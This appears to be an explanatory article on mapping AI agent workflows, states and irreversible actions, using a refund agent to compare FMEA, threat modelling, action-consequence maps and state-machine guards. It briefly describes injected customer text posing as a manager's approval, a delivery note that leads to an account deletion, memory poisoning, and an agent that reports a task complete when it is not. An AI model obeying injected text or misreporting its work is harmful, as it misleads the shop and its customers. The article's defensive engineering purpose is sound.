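# Mapping AI agent workflows and state transitions to find where actions can go wrong

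## What is being mapped: tasks, states, transitions and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool is outside software that the model can use, such as a database, a payment system or an email server, and each request to it is a tool call. When a tool call goes wrong, someone can usually fix it with little loss, for example by repeating a search or restoring a file. But calls that delete data, move money or send messages may be impossible to undo, and an agent makes them through the same mechanism as a harmless lookup.

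Mapping an agent's workflow means writing down the steps it can take, the situations those steps lead to, and the places where a wrong step does irreversible damage. Engineers do this so they can put checks in the right places before the agent runs. They borrow much of the method from safety engineering and software verification.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because the researchers could not reconstruct the longer runs that the calls belonged to. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where developers can usually go back to an earlier version, so the share is probably higher for agents that deal with customers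 and payments.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most other agents work in much the same way. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

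The model never accesses a database or a bank account directly. It produces text requesting a call, and other software carries the call out, so a check can block the call before it runs. The model also works only from the text in its prompt, which has a maximum length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. If that version left out a manager's refusal, the model would choose its next call as though nobody had refused.

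Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, separates workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A developer can list the routes through a workflow by reading its code, as with a conventional program, but can't list an agent's routes before it runs, because the model chooses one call at a time, partly in response to what the tools return. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and this unpredictability also makes agents hard to map.

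*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's route varies when it repeats a task. The study ran six large language models (LLMs) on 19 office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, which are the values the model fills into each call, were less consistent, at 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

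Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure. For example, searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person. That is fair for searches and date formats, but a variation in an argument can also mean refunding $3,000 instead of $300. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores may not hold for current ones.

When an agent's path forms during the run, the ways it can fail also change. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source projects into 34 types. Besides ordinary bugs and false statements by the model, it describes failures that arise from changing state and from environmental feedback, as when an agent keeps acting on outdated information about which files exist. The most common root cause, at 28%, was data in a form that the receiving software did not accept.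 Because 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks for building agents, the count leans towards faults in the supporting software and away from poor choices by the model.

### The example agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent with six tools to handle refund requests. This is an ordinary use of agents, and Anthropic considers customer support, including issuing refunds, a particularly promising application.

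| Tool | What it does | What anyone can undo |
|---|---|---|
| read_order | Looks up an order | Nothing to undo |
| request_approval | Asks a manager to approve a refund | Nothing to undo; no money moves |
| issue_refund | Pays the customer back | The agent has no tool for taking the money back |
| cancel_order | Cancels an order | Staff can reinstate the order until the parcel leaves |
| send_email | Writes to the customer | No one can recall the email |
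| delete_account | Deletes the customer's account | Staff can restore the account for 30 days |

The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200 and allows only one refund per order. In the standard task, a customer reports that a parcel arrived damaged and asks for $300 back. In a clean run, the agent calls read_order, then request_approval, waits for the manager to approve, calls issue_refund and finishes with send_email. The task doesn't require delete_account, but it belongs on the map because the agent can call it.

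### Traces, states and transitions

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps and their results in one run. Yagubyan formally defines a trace more narrowly as τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), where each call cᵢ pairs a tool name with its arguments, and a final response in words follows. This leaves out what the tools returned, so nobody can tell from the record whether the manager agreed. The definition in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes intermediate results and the model's reasoning. Vendors of monitoring software differ in how they use the word, as hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) points out, so it helps to check what a given product records.

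Even a full trace can be wrong about what happened in the world. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final condition of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent therefore checks both. The trace must contain an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation, and the records must show the refund as processed.

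A state is the set of facts about the task and the outside world that affect what can safely happen next. It includes whether the manager has approved the refund, but usually not the wording of the customer's complaint. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds states by combining the agent's current surroundings with any relevant history that those surroundings do not show. The refund agent needs both because an order record may look identical before and after the manager approves, but issue_refund is safe only after approval.

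Grouping steps by state can make varied behaviour look much simpler. In one example from Ma and colleagues, an agent in a text-based household game had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and it succeeded in all ten runs. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop. The researchers measure agreement at a state as the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each group of five contains 10 matching pairs, so agreement at the start was 20/45, or 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there. The ten runs' 60 actions collapsed into 11 states and 14 distinct transitions. However, the game has a small vocabulary, and the result depends on which situations the researchers treat as equivalent.

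A transition is a change from one state to another. It is usually caused by a tool call, but it can also be caused by time. For example, a deleted account becomes unrecoverable after 30 days, whatever the agent does. A state is reachable if some permitted sequence of transitions leads to it from the starting state. A guard is a condition, checked by ordinary software, that must hold before a transition may happen. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss someone cares about.

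The diagram for the standard task has five circles in a row: request received, order read, approval granted, refund paid, customer told. An arrow leads from each circle to the next, labelled with the call that causes the change. The arrow into "approval granted" also requires the manager's approval. Below the row is a sixth circle, "refund paid without approval", which is a hazard. An arrow labelled issue_refund runs to it directly from "order read", and a guard blocks that arrow by checking the approval record. A seventh circle, "refund paid twice", is connected to "refund paid". An agent could reach it by repeating issue_refund after a slow response, unless a second guard checks whether the order already has a refund.

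The full set of states is larger than the picture shows. Five facts combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 ways: approval (none, granted or refused), refund (paid or not), order (active or cancelled), customer (emailed or not) and account (active, deleted but restorable, or gone). A guard that requires approval before the $300 goes out makes 24 of these states unreachable, those with a paid refund but no granted approval. Whoever chooses the facts also determines, perhaps without noticing, which hazards the map can show. This list records only whether the shop has paid a refund, so none of the 72 states can represent a double refund.

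### How tools reach the agent

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to agents and calling them. Each tool has a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it accepts. The harness gets a list of tools from a server, passes it to the model, and sends back whatever calls the model requests. The official MCP documentation calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the protocol's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory alone, so the person who maps an agent often did not write its tools.

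The July release removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to link one call to the next now returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. For the refund agent, the protocol therefore doesn't record whether an order has already been refunded. The shop's own records must include that fact, and the guard on issue_refund must check them.

Tools can also carry hints about their risk. A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the four main hints, which cover whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. An agent's software must still treat the hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes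 files.

None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. The post advises developers to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer following this advice would correctly mark send_email as non-destructive, even though no one can take back a sent email.

### Irreversible and high-impact actions

An action is irreversible if no one can undo its effects with the authority and recovery tools available. It is high-impact if it can do serious harm, whether or not anyone can undo it. People often confuse the two. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but has almost no impact, while deleting a database with no backup is irreversible and may ruin the company. Editing a private file is neither irreversible nor high-impact, as long as the old version survives.

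A large refund is high-impact, but whether the shop can reverse it depends on when it tries. The shop may be able to stop a payment that is still pending, but once the money has arrived, it can only ask the customer to send it back. If the customer agrees, the repayment is compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without exactly restoring the original state.

Anthropic's usage data shows the same separation between risk and irreversibility. Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, even though nobody can unsend them, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, even though engineers can often roll those back. These are a model's estimates averaged over groups of similar calls, so the gap between them is more informative than the exact scores. If a shop required human approval only for irreversible actions,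 its agent would have to wait before sending each thank-you email. It could still make a mistaken delete_account call without approval, because staff can reverse the deletion, but the customer would be locked out until they did.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, uses three factors to judge how closely an agent needs monitoring: stakes, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be; reversibility, or how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards; and affordances, or what the agent's design enables it to do. Agents need more monitoring when they can choose their tools freely or retain memory across sessions, and less when their tools and workflows are predefined.

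The stakes are high for the refund agent because it handles payments and personal data. Partnership on AI's report lists financial transactions, deletions and sent communications as irreversible, but the shop's staff can restore a deleted account for 30 days. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, writes more carefully that agents take actions that "can't necessarily be undone". Cancelling an order is normally reversible, but in the standard task the parcel has already reached the customer, so a mistaken cancel_order would be permanent. Reversibility therefore depends on both the tool and the state in which the agent calls it, which is one reason some researchers grade reversibility in several classes.

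Affordances are the factor the shop controls most directly. The agent has a fixed set of tools but chooses their order freely, which puts it somewhere between the report's constrained and unconstrained examples. If the shop removed delete_account, the account could only be active, and the 72 combinations would fall to 24 even before any guards were added.

Engineers and researchers map an AI agent in six ways. They examine the steps of its task, its permitted states, the control loops around it, its recorded runs, the probabilities of reaching a dangerous state, or its individual actions. These methods differ on whether a map can cover what an agent will do, whether the dangerous step is the harmful act or an earlier decision, and whether stopping the agent at marked points works.

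## Walking through the task step by step and asking how each step can fail

The oldest way to map a task is to draw it as a sequence of steps and ask how each one could go wrong. A shop can do this before its refund agent has ever run, without logs or special software. The people who know most about refunds, such as the manager who approves them, can read the drawing and correct it. The drawing can also reveal missing steps. If the shop forgot to plan for the manager's holiday, software won't report that as an error, but someone following the arrows may ask what the agent does when the manager doesn't answer.

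Salesforce's developer training course *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks* describes an invented case in which an agent gathers financial data and compiles a compliance report, a person reviews it, and the agent emails it to the regulator. The regulator never receives it, but the agent reports that it completed every step. The reviewer may have signed off without checking that the agent had started sending the report, or the agent's permission to send email may have expired without triggering an alert. Testing only the report generator would miss both problems.

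### Flowcharts and data-flow diagrams

A flowchart has boxes for actions, diamonds for decisions and arrows for what comes next. For the refund agent, the first box is "read the order", followed by a diamond asking whether the refund is above $200. If it is, the next box is "ask the manager", followed by a diamond asking whether the manager approved. If so, the next step is payment, and if not, it is an email declining the refund. This chart has no arrow for a manager who never replies, so the shop has to decide what should happen then.

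A data-flow diagram shows where information comes from and where it goes. It includes the processes that handle data, the places that store it, outside parties such as the customer, and arrows labelled with the data that moves between them. Analysts add trust boundaries, lines that mark where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. The refund agent has one boundary with the customer and another with the payment system.

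At the first boundary, the customer's complaint and the manager's answer both reach the model as text in the same prompt. A customer could write that a manager has already approved the refund, and the model might treat this as a real approval. The flowchart leaves this problem out because its diamond labelled "approved?" doesn't show who supplies the answer.

The data-flow diagram doesn't show the order of events, so its arrows would look the same if the agent paid first and asked for approval afterwards. The shop needs the flowchart to see that the approval check must come before the payment, and the data-flow diagram to see that the check must read the manager's own record instead of the prompt.

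### Threat modelling for a whole workflow

Threat modelling means working out how a system operates, what could go wrong and what to do about it. Many developers know it through STRIDE, a checklist of six technical threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A developer applying STRIDE to the shop's payment service might ask whether an outsider could pose as the agent or alter the amount of a refund on its way to the bank.

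Other schemes divide the agent itself into parts. MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance scheme, splits agent systems into seven layers, including the underlying models and their data. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, draws on it in its guidance. Splitting the system this way helps a specialist examine one layer thoroughly, but the agent can still pay a refund that nobody approved even if every layer is secure.

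Salesforce recommends modelling the business workflow before turning to STRIDE, because missing approvals, silent failures and unclear hand-offs don't appear in a code editor. Its method has four steps:

1. Choose one process and list its steps from start to finish, including what triggers it.
2. Mark each point where the agent deals with people, data or other systems.
3. At each point, ask what could go wrong, what happens if the agent decides wrongly or acts too early or too late, and who could exploit the step.
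4. For each risk, decide whether to fix it, monitor it or accept it.

Asking about timing reveals an ambiguity in Salesforce's sample customer-support workflow, where the agent responds to the customer and a human approves afterwards. This order is fine if "responds" means drafting a reply, but if it means sending one, the refund agent would promise the customer $300 before the manager had seen the request.

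The method gives little help in choosing between risks. Salesforce tells readers to pick their top three, and a team will probably pick the ones it finds easiest to imagine.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) puts the same questions into a table with scores. The US military issued a formal procedure in 1949 for working out how equipment failures would affect a mission and people's safety, and revised it in 1980. Other industries adopted FMEA later. The table contains only the failures that someone thought of, although IBM's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)?* describes the method as identifying "all possible failures" before they occur.

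Each row covers one failure mode, meaning one way a step can fail. The columns record its effect, its cause and any existing check, followed by three scores from 1 to 10. Gaius' *FMEA Framework*, the documentation of a software project that adapted the method, defines the ends of each scale. Severity runs from negligible to total failure, and occurrence from rare to frequent. Detection runs from 1 for a failure that someone always catches in time to 10 for an invisible one, so a high score is bad on all three scales. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

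RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and analysts deal with the highest numbers first. Here is a table for the refund agent, with invented scores, before the shop adds any guards:

| Tool | How it fails | Effect | Likely cause | Existing check | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund | Pays twice | Shop loses $300 | Agent tries again after a slow reply | Monthly review of accounts | 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 |
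| request_approval | Omits an earlier refusal | A second manager approves what the first refused | Condensed conversation left the refusal out | None | 6 × 2 × 8 = 96 |
| read_order | Opens another customer's order | Agent assesses the wrong purchase | Mistyped order number | Agent compares names | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 |
| send_email | Promises the wrong payment date | Customer complains | Agent guesses the date | Template check catches most errors | 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 |
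| delete_account | Deletes the account for good | Customer loses the account and its history | Agent misreads a request to remove one order | Customer usually complains within 30 days | 10 × 1 × 3 = 30 |

The first row is a sensible place to start, since double refunds are fairly likely and the shop may not notice them for weeks. But the worst outcome in the table, the permanent loss of an account, comes last, below an email with the wrong date. The scores that put it there are reasonable. Deletion scores 1 for occurrence because refund tasks never require it, and 3 for detection because a customer who can't log in will usually complain while staff can still restore the account.

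The trouble is that the three scores are rankings, and the formula multiplies them as though they were quantities. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a simple measure of risk that uses real quantities:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is the chance of a violation multiplied by the average severity when one happens. Suppose an email with a wrong date gets past the checks in one run out of 100 and costs the shop $5 in staff time, while a deletion permanently loses an account in one run out of 10,000 and costs $2,000. The email then costs an average of 5 cents per run and the deletion 20 cents, so the deletion carries four times the risk. A lost account costs 400 times as much as a bad email, but the severity scores of 10 and 3 reduce this ratio to about three. Pan and colleagues note that agent failures often follow this pattern, where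 most do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

Multiplying the ratings also discards information. An RPN of 30 could describe a permanent deletion at 10 × 1 × 3 or a trivial glitch that happens constantly at 1 × 10 × 3. Small changes in judgement can also reorder the list. If the analyst raised the occurrence of deletion from 1 to 2, its RPN would double to 60 and tie with reading the wrong order. A shop that has just built its agent has no data for choosing between those two occurrence ratings.

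The usual fix is to treat high-severity failures separately. For example, a team might require that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 have its own safeguard, whatever its RPN. The joint handbook that American and German car industry bodies published in 2019 replaces the RPN with a table that gives severity the most weight. Under either approach, the shop would have to deal with delete_account early, most simply by removing the tool.

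This repair depends on the severity score being right. An analyst who remembers that staff can restore accounts might give deletion a 6, and the rule would then miss it. Published ratings are no more reliable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls its own severity ratings for agent failures illustrative and unvalidated. It bases them partly on how easily someone could detect the harm beforehand. FMEA scores detection in a separate column, so copying one of these ratings into an FMEA table would count detection twice.

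FMEA also takes a lot of time and depends heavily on expert experience, as *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes in radiotherapy. Language models can draft the rows more quickly, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that their severity, occurrence and detection scores are inconsistent and that people still need to check them. It therefore makes sense to let a model suggest failures and leave the scoring to people who know the business.

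### Tests of FMEA on agent systems

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing severity-first sorting. The researchers applied FMEA to the warnings that monitoring software produces while an agent system runs, instead of using it to predict failures at the design stage. Their system read synthetic audit documents for fictional companies. They prepared 120 sets of documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets, and ran the system 220 times. They deliberately chose an unfinished system with known defects, including one that made it treat every document as an invoice.

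The monitors produced 10,453 warnings. Boston and colleagues sorted them by severity, using four levels from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. They left out probability and exposure because a single artificial test could not supply realistic values for either. The rules sent the 243 critical warnings to a person and the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which cut the human workload by a factor of 43.

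That reduction is real, but it doesn't show that the right warnings reached a person. The researchers assigned each monitor a suggested severity in advance, and every warning ended up with its monitor's level, so the experiment never checked whether the levels were correct. Of the 243 critical warnings, 220 came from hidden files that the simulator had counted by mistake. The planted errors made no detectable difference to the warnings because the system's own defects masked their effect. No warning reached the catastrophic level, so the study doesn't test how the method would handle something like a permanent deletion.

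Pan and colleagues use FMEA at the design stage. Their table for AI systems lists 12 kinds of failure with causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. The row for unsafe actions includes causes such as excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to roll back, and controls such as giving the agent as few permissions as possible and requiring independent approval for each action. An analyst could apply this row directly to delete_account. But the paper's case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated perception errors, so they provide no evidence that the table finds failures in agents that call tools.

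### Action-consequence mapping

A walk through the standard refund task would never reach delete_account, which appears in the FMEA table above only because the analyst thought to add it. Action-consequence mapping avoids this gap by starting from the list of tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposed the method in a profile that adapts the US government's AI Risk Management Framework to agents. *Mapping What an Agent Actually Does*, an online guide from Building Agentic Enterprise, explains how it works.

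For every tool the agent can call, the analyst records five things:

- what the tool does in the world
- whether anyone can reverse it
- how far the damage could spread, from one record to the whole company
- what authority the call requires
- what happens when the call fails

Most of the answers for issue_refund are already in the shop's tool list and refund rules, and a mistake would affect one customer and the shop's accounts. The shop still has to decide what happens when the call fails, because otherwise the model may try again and refund the customer twice. In the guide's sample table, a failed customer lookup leads to a retry, but a failed refund stops the agent and alerts someone.

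The analyst then draws an arrow wherever one tool's output becomes another tool's input. The price from read_order goes into both request_approval and issue_refund. If the agent opens the wrong order, the manager sees the same wrong price that the agent is about to refund, and may not catch the mistake without looking up the order independently. This shared dependence is easy to miss in the FMEA table, which lists each failure in a separate row.

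The arrows can also show where reversible actions combine into an irreversible one, which is where, according to the guide, "the worst surprises appear". Suppose the shop runs a nightly job that erases cancelled orders with no account attached. Staff can normally undo an order cancellation or an account deletion on its own. But if the agent does both on the same afternoon, the job erases the order overnight, and restoring the account won't bring it back.

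Most analysts will draw only the arrows that the task needs, but the agent can follow many more. Tool results pass through the model's prompt, so the output of any of the six tools can influence the input of any tool, which makes 36 possible arrows. For example, read_order might return a delivery note in which the customer wrote "please remove me from your system", and the model might respond by calling delete_account. Some safety engineers object that even a complete set of arrows isn't enough, because harm often comes from interactions between parts that each work as designed.

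The guide recommends a one-page map that includes the table, the person who authorised the agent, the procedure for shutting it down and the date of the next review. It also advises teams with several agents to draw both the normal route and what happens after an error. In the most damaging failures its authors have seen, one agent's response to a tool error triggered further retries that turned a small mistake into a large one. They give no details of these cases, so this is practitioners' advice and not a measured result.

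### Using past failures as prompts

These methods all depend on someone thinking of the right failure, and a list of failures seen elsewhere can help. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives such a list, based on 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss bugs.

They collected the first group by searching five years of papers up to mid-2025. For the second group, they searched GitHub for terms about agents combined with words such as "crash", "timeout" and "wrong tool". This produced about 7,000 hits, which they reduced to 467 bug reports and proposed code changes from 229 projects. One report can describe several failures, so they used a language model to split the reports into single faults and then checked the results by hand.

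The researchers sorted the failures into 65 types and recorded the stage at which each failure arose and the ability it involved. The stages run from the model's original training, through understanding the goal and planning, to carrying out the work and writing the final answer. The abilities include reasoning, learning and actuation (carrying out actions such as tool calls). A second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures. Agreement was between 0.65 and 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single label.

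| Where or how the failure arose | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| While carrying out the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| In actuation | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| During planning | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| In the model or its training | 30.2% | 6.0% |
| An outside tool or interface failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |

On GitHub, nearly 65% of failures arose in actuation, when the agent was calling tools and running code, compared with 14% in the papers. Of those actuation failures on GitHub, 61% came from conditions outside the agent, such as a service that was down. The right repair for a failed call can therefore depend on its cause. If the agent invented an argument, the shop should check arguments before sending them, but if the payment company changed its interface, no improvement to the agent will help.

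Li and colleagues do not establish why the two sources differ. The gap remained when they excluded the ten largest projects, and when they compared GitHub only with the 22 papers that studied language-model agents empirically. A few large projects or theoretical papers therefore can't explain it. Developers may report what they can see, and a crashed tool call is much more visible than a poor plan. The labelling rules probably widened the gap too. When a report didn't show where a fault began, the researchers recorded the stage where it first became visible, so a bad plan that ended in a failed call could count as a failure in carrying out the work.

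The GitHub searches ended in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes, but the categories seem more durable. Li and colleagues later collected 69 failures from newer papers, up to September 2026, and 68 of them fit an existing type.

An analyst can use the list by taking one step of the task and going through the types. For issue_refund, it prompts questions like these:

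- **Outside tool failure:** If the payment company sends the money but its reply gets lost, will the agent pay again?
- **Tool misuse:** If the agent enters the order number as the amount, will anything reject a refund of $48,213?
- **Input formatting:** If an order record shows "300,00", will the payment system read it as $300 or $30,000?
- **Mismatch between plan and execution:** If the agent plans to ask for approval but pays first, will any software stop it?

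The first question leads to the double refund already in the FMEA table, and the other three each add a new row. With six tools and 65 types, there are 390 combinations, though an analyst can dismiss most in seconds. For deliberate attacks, the shop could add a list that security specialists compiled. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), for example, singles out memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory.

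Copying the percentages into the occurrence column would be a mistake. Outside tools account for 26.3% of the GitHub failures, but nobody knows how many tool calls succeeded in those projects, so the figure doesn't give a failure rate. Pan and colleagues likewise use incident reports only to identify causes, because the reports don't record how much the systems were used. To estimate occurrence, the shop would have to count its own refund attempts and failures. The percentages don't measure harm either, since a failed search and a $30,000 refund would each count as one failure.

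## Fixing the permitted states and transitions in advance

An FMEA table can list the risk that the agent pays before it asks for approval, but it can't stop the payment. The shop can stop it by writing the workflow as a finite-state machine, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. Ordinary software keeps track of the current state and blocks any tool call that the rules don't permit there. The model still reads the complaint, writes the email and chooses the next step, but only from the permitted transitions.

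The case for doing this rests on how small risks add up over a long task. WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, a paper on turning written instructions into state machines, give a formula for it. Let εₜ be the chance that the model breaks a rule at step t, having followed the rules until then. The chance that it breaks at least one rule in K steps is:

F = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_K)

A model that follows the rules 99% of the time at each of 20 steps will break at least one in about 18% of runs. Better instructions can make a violation less likely at each step, but the model still has to apply them every time. The model can't break a rule that software enforces, as long as the designers wrote the rule correctly and the software has the right facts.

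### The transition table

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, a framework for running language models inside state machines, define the rules for moving between states as a function:

δ: S × T × G → A × S

Here S is the set of states, T the events, G the guards and A the actions. An event is whatever triggers a transition, such as a tool call, a manager's answer or a timeout. Given the current state, an event and a guard that holds, the function returns the action to carry out and the next state. A transition table writes this out with one row per transition:

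| Current state | Event | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request received | Agent calls read_order | The order belongs to this customer | Order checked |
| Order checked | Manager approves | The approval covers this order and amount | Refund approved |
| Refund approved | Agent calls issue_refund | The amount matches the approval | Refund paid |
| Refund paid | Agent calls send_email | The address is the one on the order | Customer told |

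The software blocks every call that has no row in the table of permitted transitions. Since delete_account has no row, the agent can't call it. Nobody had to imagine how that call might go wrong, as they would with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

A guard has to test the state of the task, not just which tool the agent called last. *Turnslide* (2026), which uses state machines to generate practice conversations for models, gives the example of a car whose engine starts only if the doors are locked and the driver is pressing the brake. A graph that records only which tool may follow which can't represent these conditions. In the shop, issue_refund may follow request_approval, but it must not run if the manager said no.

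Large tables become repetitive. If staff should be able to stop the agent at any point, the designer needs a "staff stop the agent" row for every state. The designer can avoid this by using hierarchical states, which group several states inside a parent state, such as "refund open". A transition defined for the parent applies to every state inside it, so one row is enough.

### Checking reachability by listing every state

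Because the list of states is finite, a short program can find every state the agent could reach. It begins with the starting state, follows each transition whose guard holds, and adds any new state to its list. It then does the same from the new states until no more turn up. If a hazardous state isn't on the final list, no sequence of permitted calls leads to it. Testing can't establish this, since it covers only the runs that happened.

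Suppose the shop records four yes/no facts about the $300 refund: order checked (C), approval given (A), refunded (R) and emailed (E). There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Each fact starts as "no", and a single event changes it to "yes": a read_order call for C, the manager's approval for A, an issue_refund call for R and a send_email call for E.

With no guards, the agent can reach all 16 states. It can issue a refund from any of the eight states where R is "no", and six of those eight lack the order check, the approval or both. The shop then adds an approval guard, which permits issue_refund only when C and A are both "yes". All eight states without a refund remain reachable, but only two of the eight with a refund do. Adding an email guard, which permits send_email only after the refund, removes the four states in which the customer has received the email but not the refund.

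| Guards | Reachable states | Transitions that issue a refund | Of these, without both C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Approval guard | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Approval and email guards | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The six remaining states are few enough to read through. In one of them, the manager has approved the refund but nobody has checked the order. The agent can't pay from that state, but the manager has decided without the facts. Requiring the order check before request_approval would remove this state and leave five.

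The email guard also means that if the manager refuses, the agent can never write to the customer to explain. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before it runs, tests for such dead ends by requiring at least one way forward from every unfinished state. The test would work here only if A had a separate value for "refused", because with just "yes" and "no", a refusal looks the same as an answer that hasn't arrived yet.

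A similar search can show whether the agent could skip a required step. WorldBuilder013 and Li delete the states that perform the step and check whether the task can still reach a successful end. If the shop deleted the manager's approval from its map and "refund paid" were still reachable, the map would contain a route that skips the approval.

These checks take almost no time with 16 states, though each extra yes/no fact doubles the number of combinations.

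### A refund with an unknown result

The six-state map also doesn't prevent the double refund in the FMEA table. If the payment company's reply times out, the shop's software leaves R at "no" even though the $300 has gone out. The order check and the approval are still in place, so the guard lets the agent call issue_refund again, and the customer receives $600. Adding "R must be no" to the guard wouldn't help, because R is still "no" when the agent tries again.

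The reachability search can't find this mistake, because R has no value for "requested, result unknown". The shop needs to add that value and have the software set it before the request goes out. The guard must then permit issue_refund only when R is "no", which blocks the second call. R changes to "paid" if the payment company's records show the refund, and back to "no" only if the company confirms that it sent nothing. The email guard must require "paid", so that the agent doesn't promise a refund that was never sent.

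There are now 24 combinations, of which seven are reachable. The example agent has no tool for looking up a payment, so the new state would be a dead end. The shop must either add that tool or send these cases to staff.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies this rule when it checks an agent's tool calls. The software records a reservation before it runs a tool, and later marks the result as successful, failed or unknown. If the result is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the software doesn't automatically try again. This protects actions that should happen only once, but a designer still has to identify them.

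### How software enforces a guard

LeanGuard sits between the model and its tools. It takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of earlier events, so a customer can't pass the check just by writing that a manager has approved the refund. LeanGuard blocks the tool call if a fact is missing. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the software applies the rules exactly as written.

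They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, using five fairly small models from the Qwen family. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 runs; with it, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the software only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also told the model which rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9% could be due to chance.

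The zero is not very surprising, because the same rules both define a forbidden call and block it. The researchers had a language model judge the runs against the companies' full written policies. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of guarded runs with explanations. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements missing from the formal rules.

*MENTOR* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is writing the call. It changes the probabilities of the model's next words so that the model doesn't choose an unsafe tool name or argument. It treats a tool's name as unsafe only if every possible call to that tool would be unsafe. The refund agent therefore couldn't write issue_refund before the manager's approval, and afterwards it could write the name but not a wrong amount. This avoids wasted attempts, but it requires control over how the model generates text,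 whereas LeanGuard needs only the finished call.

### State machines in language-model agents

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied state machines to language-model agents mainly to help them finish tasks. SHERPA followed in 2025, and *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a state machine for long engineering simulations. Developers set the states in all three systems, but the systems differ in how the next transition is chosen.

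| System | Who picks the next transition | Tasks in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| StateFlow, Wu and colleagues | Mostly fixed rules, such as looking for "Error" in a tool's output; sometimes a model | Database queries, computer commands, a household text game |
| SHERPA, Chen and colleagues | A fixed rule or a model | Writing code, naming parts of a software design, answering questions about a scene |
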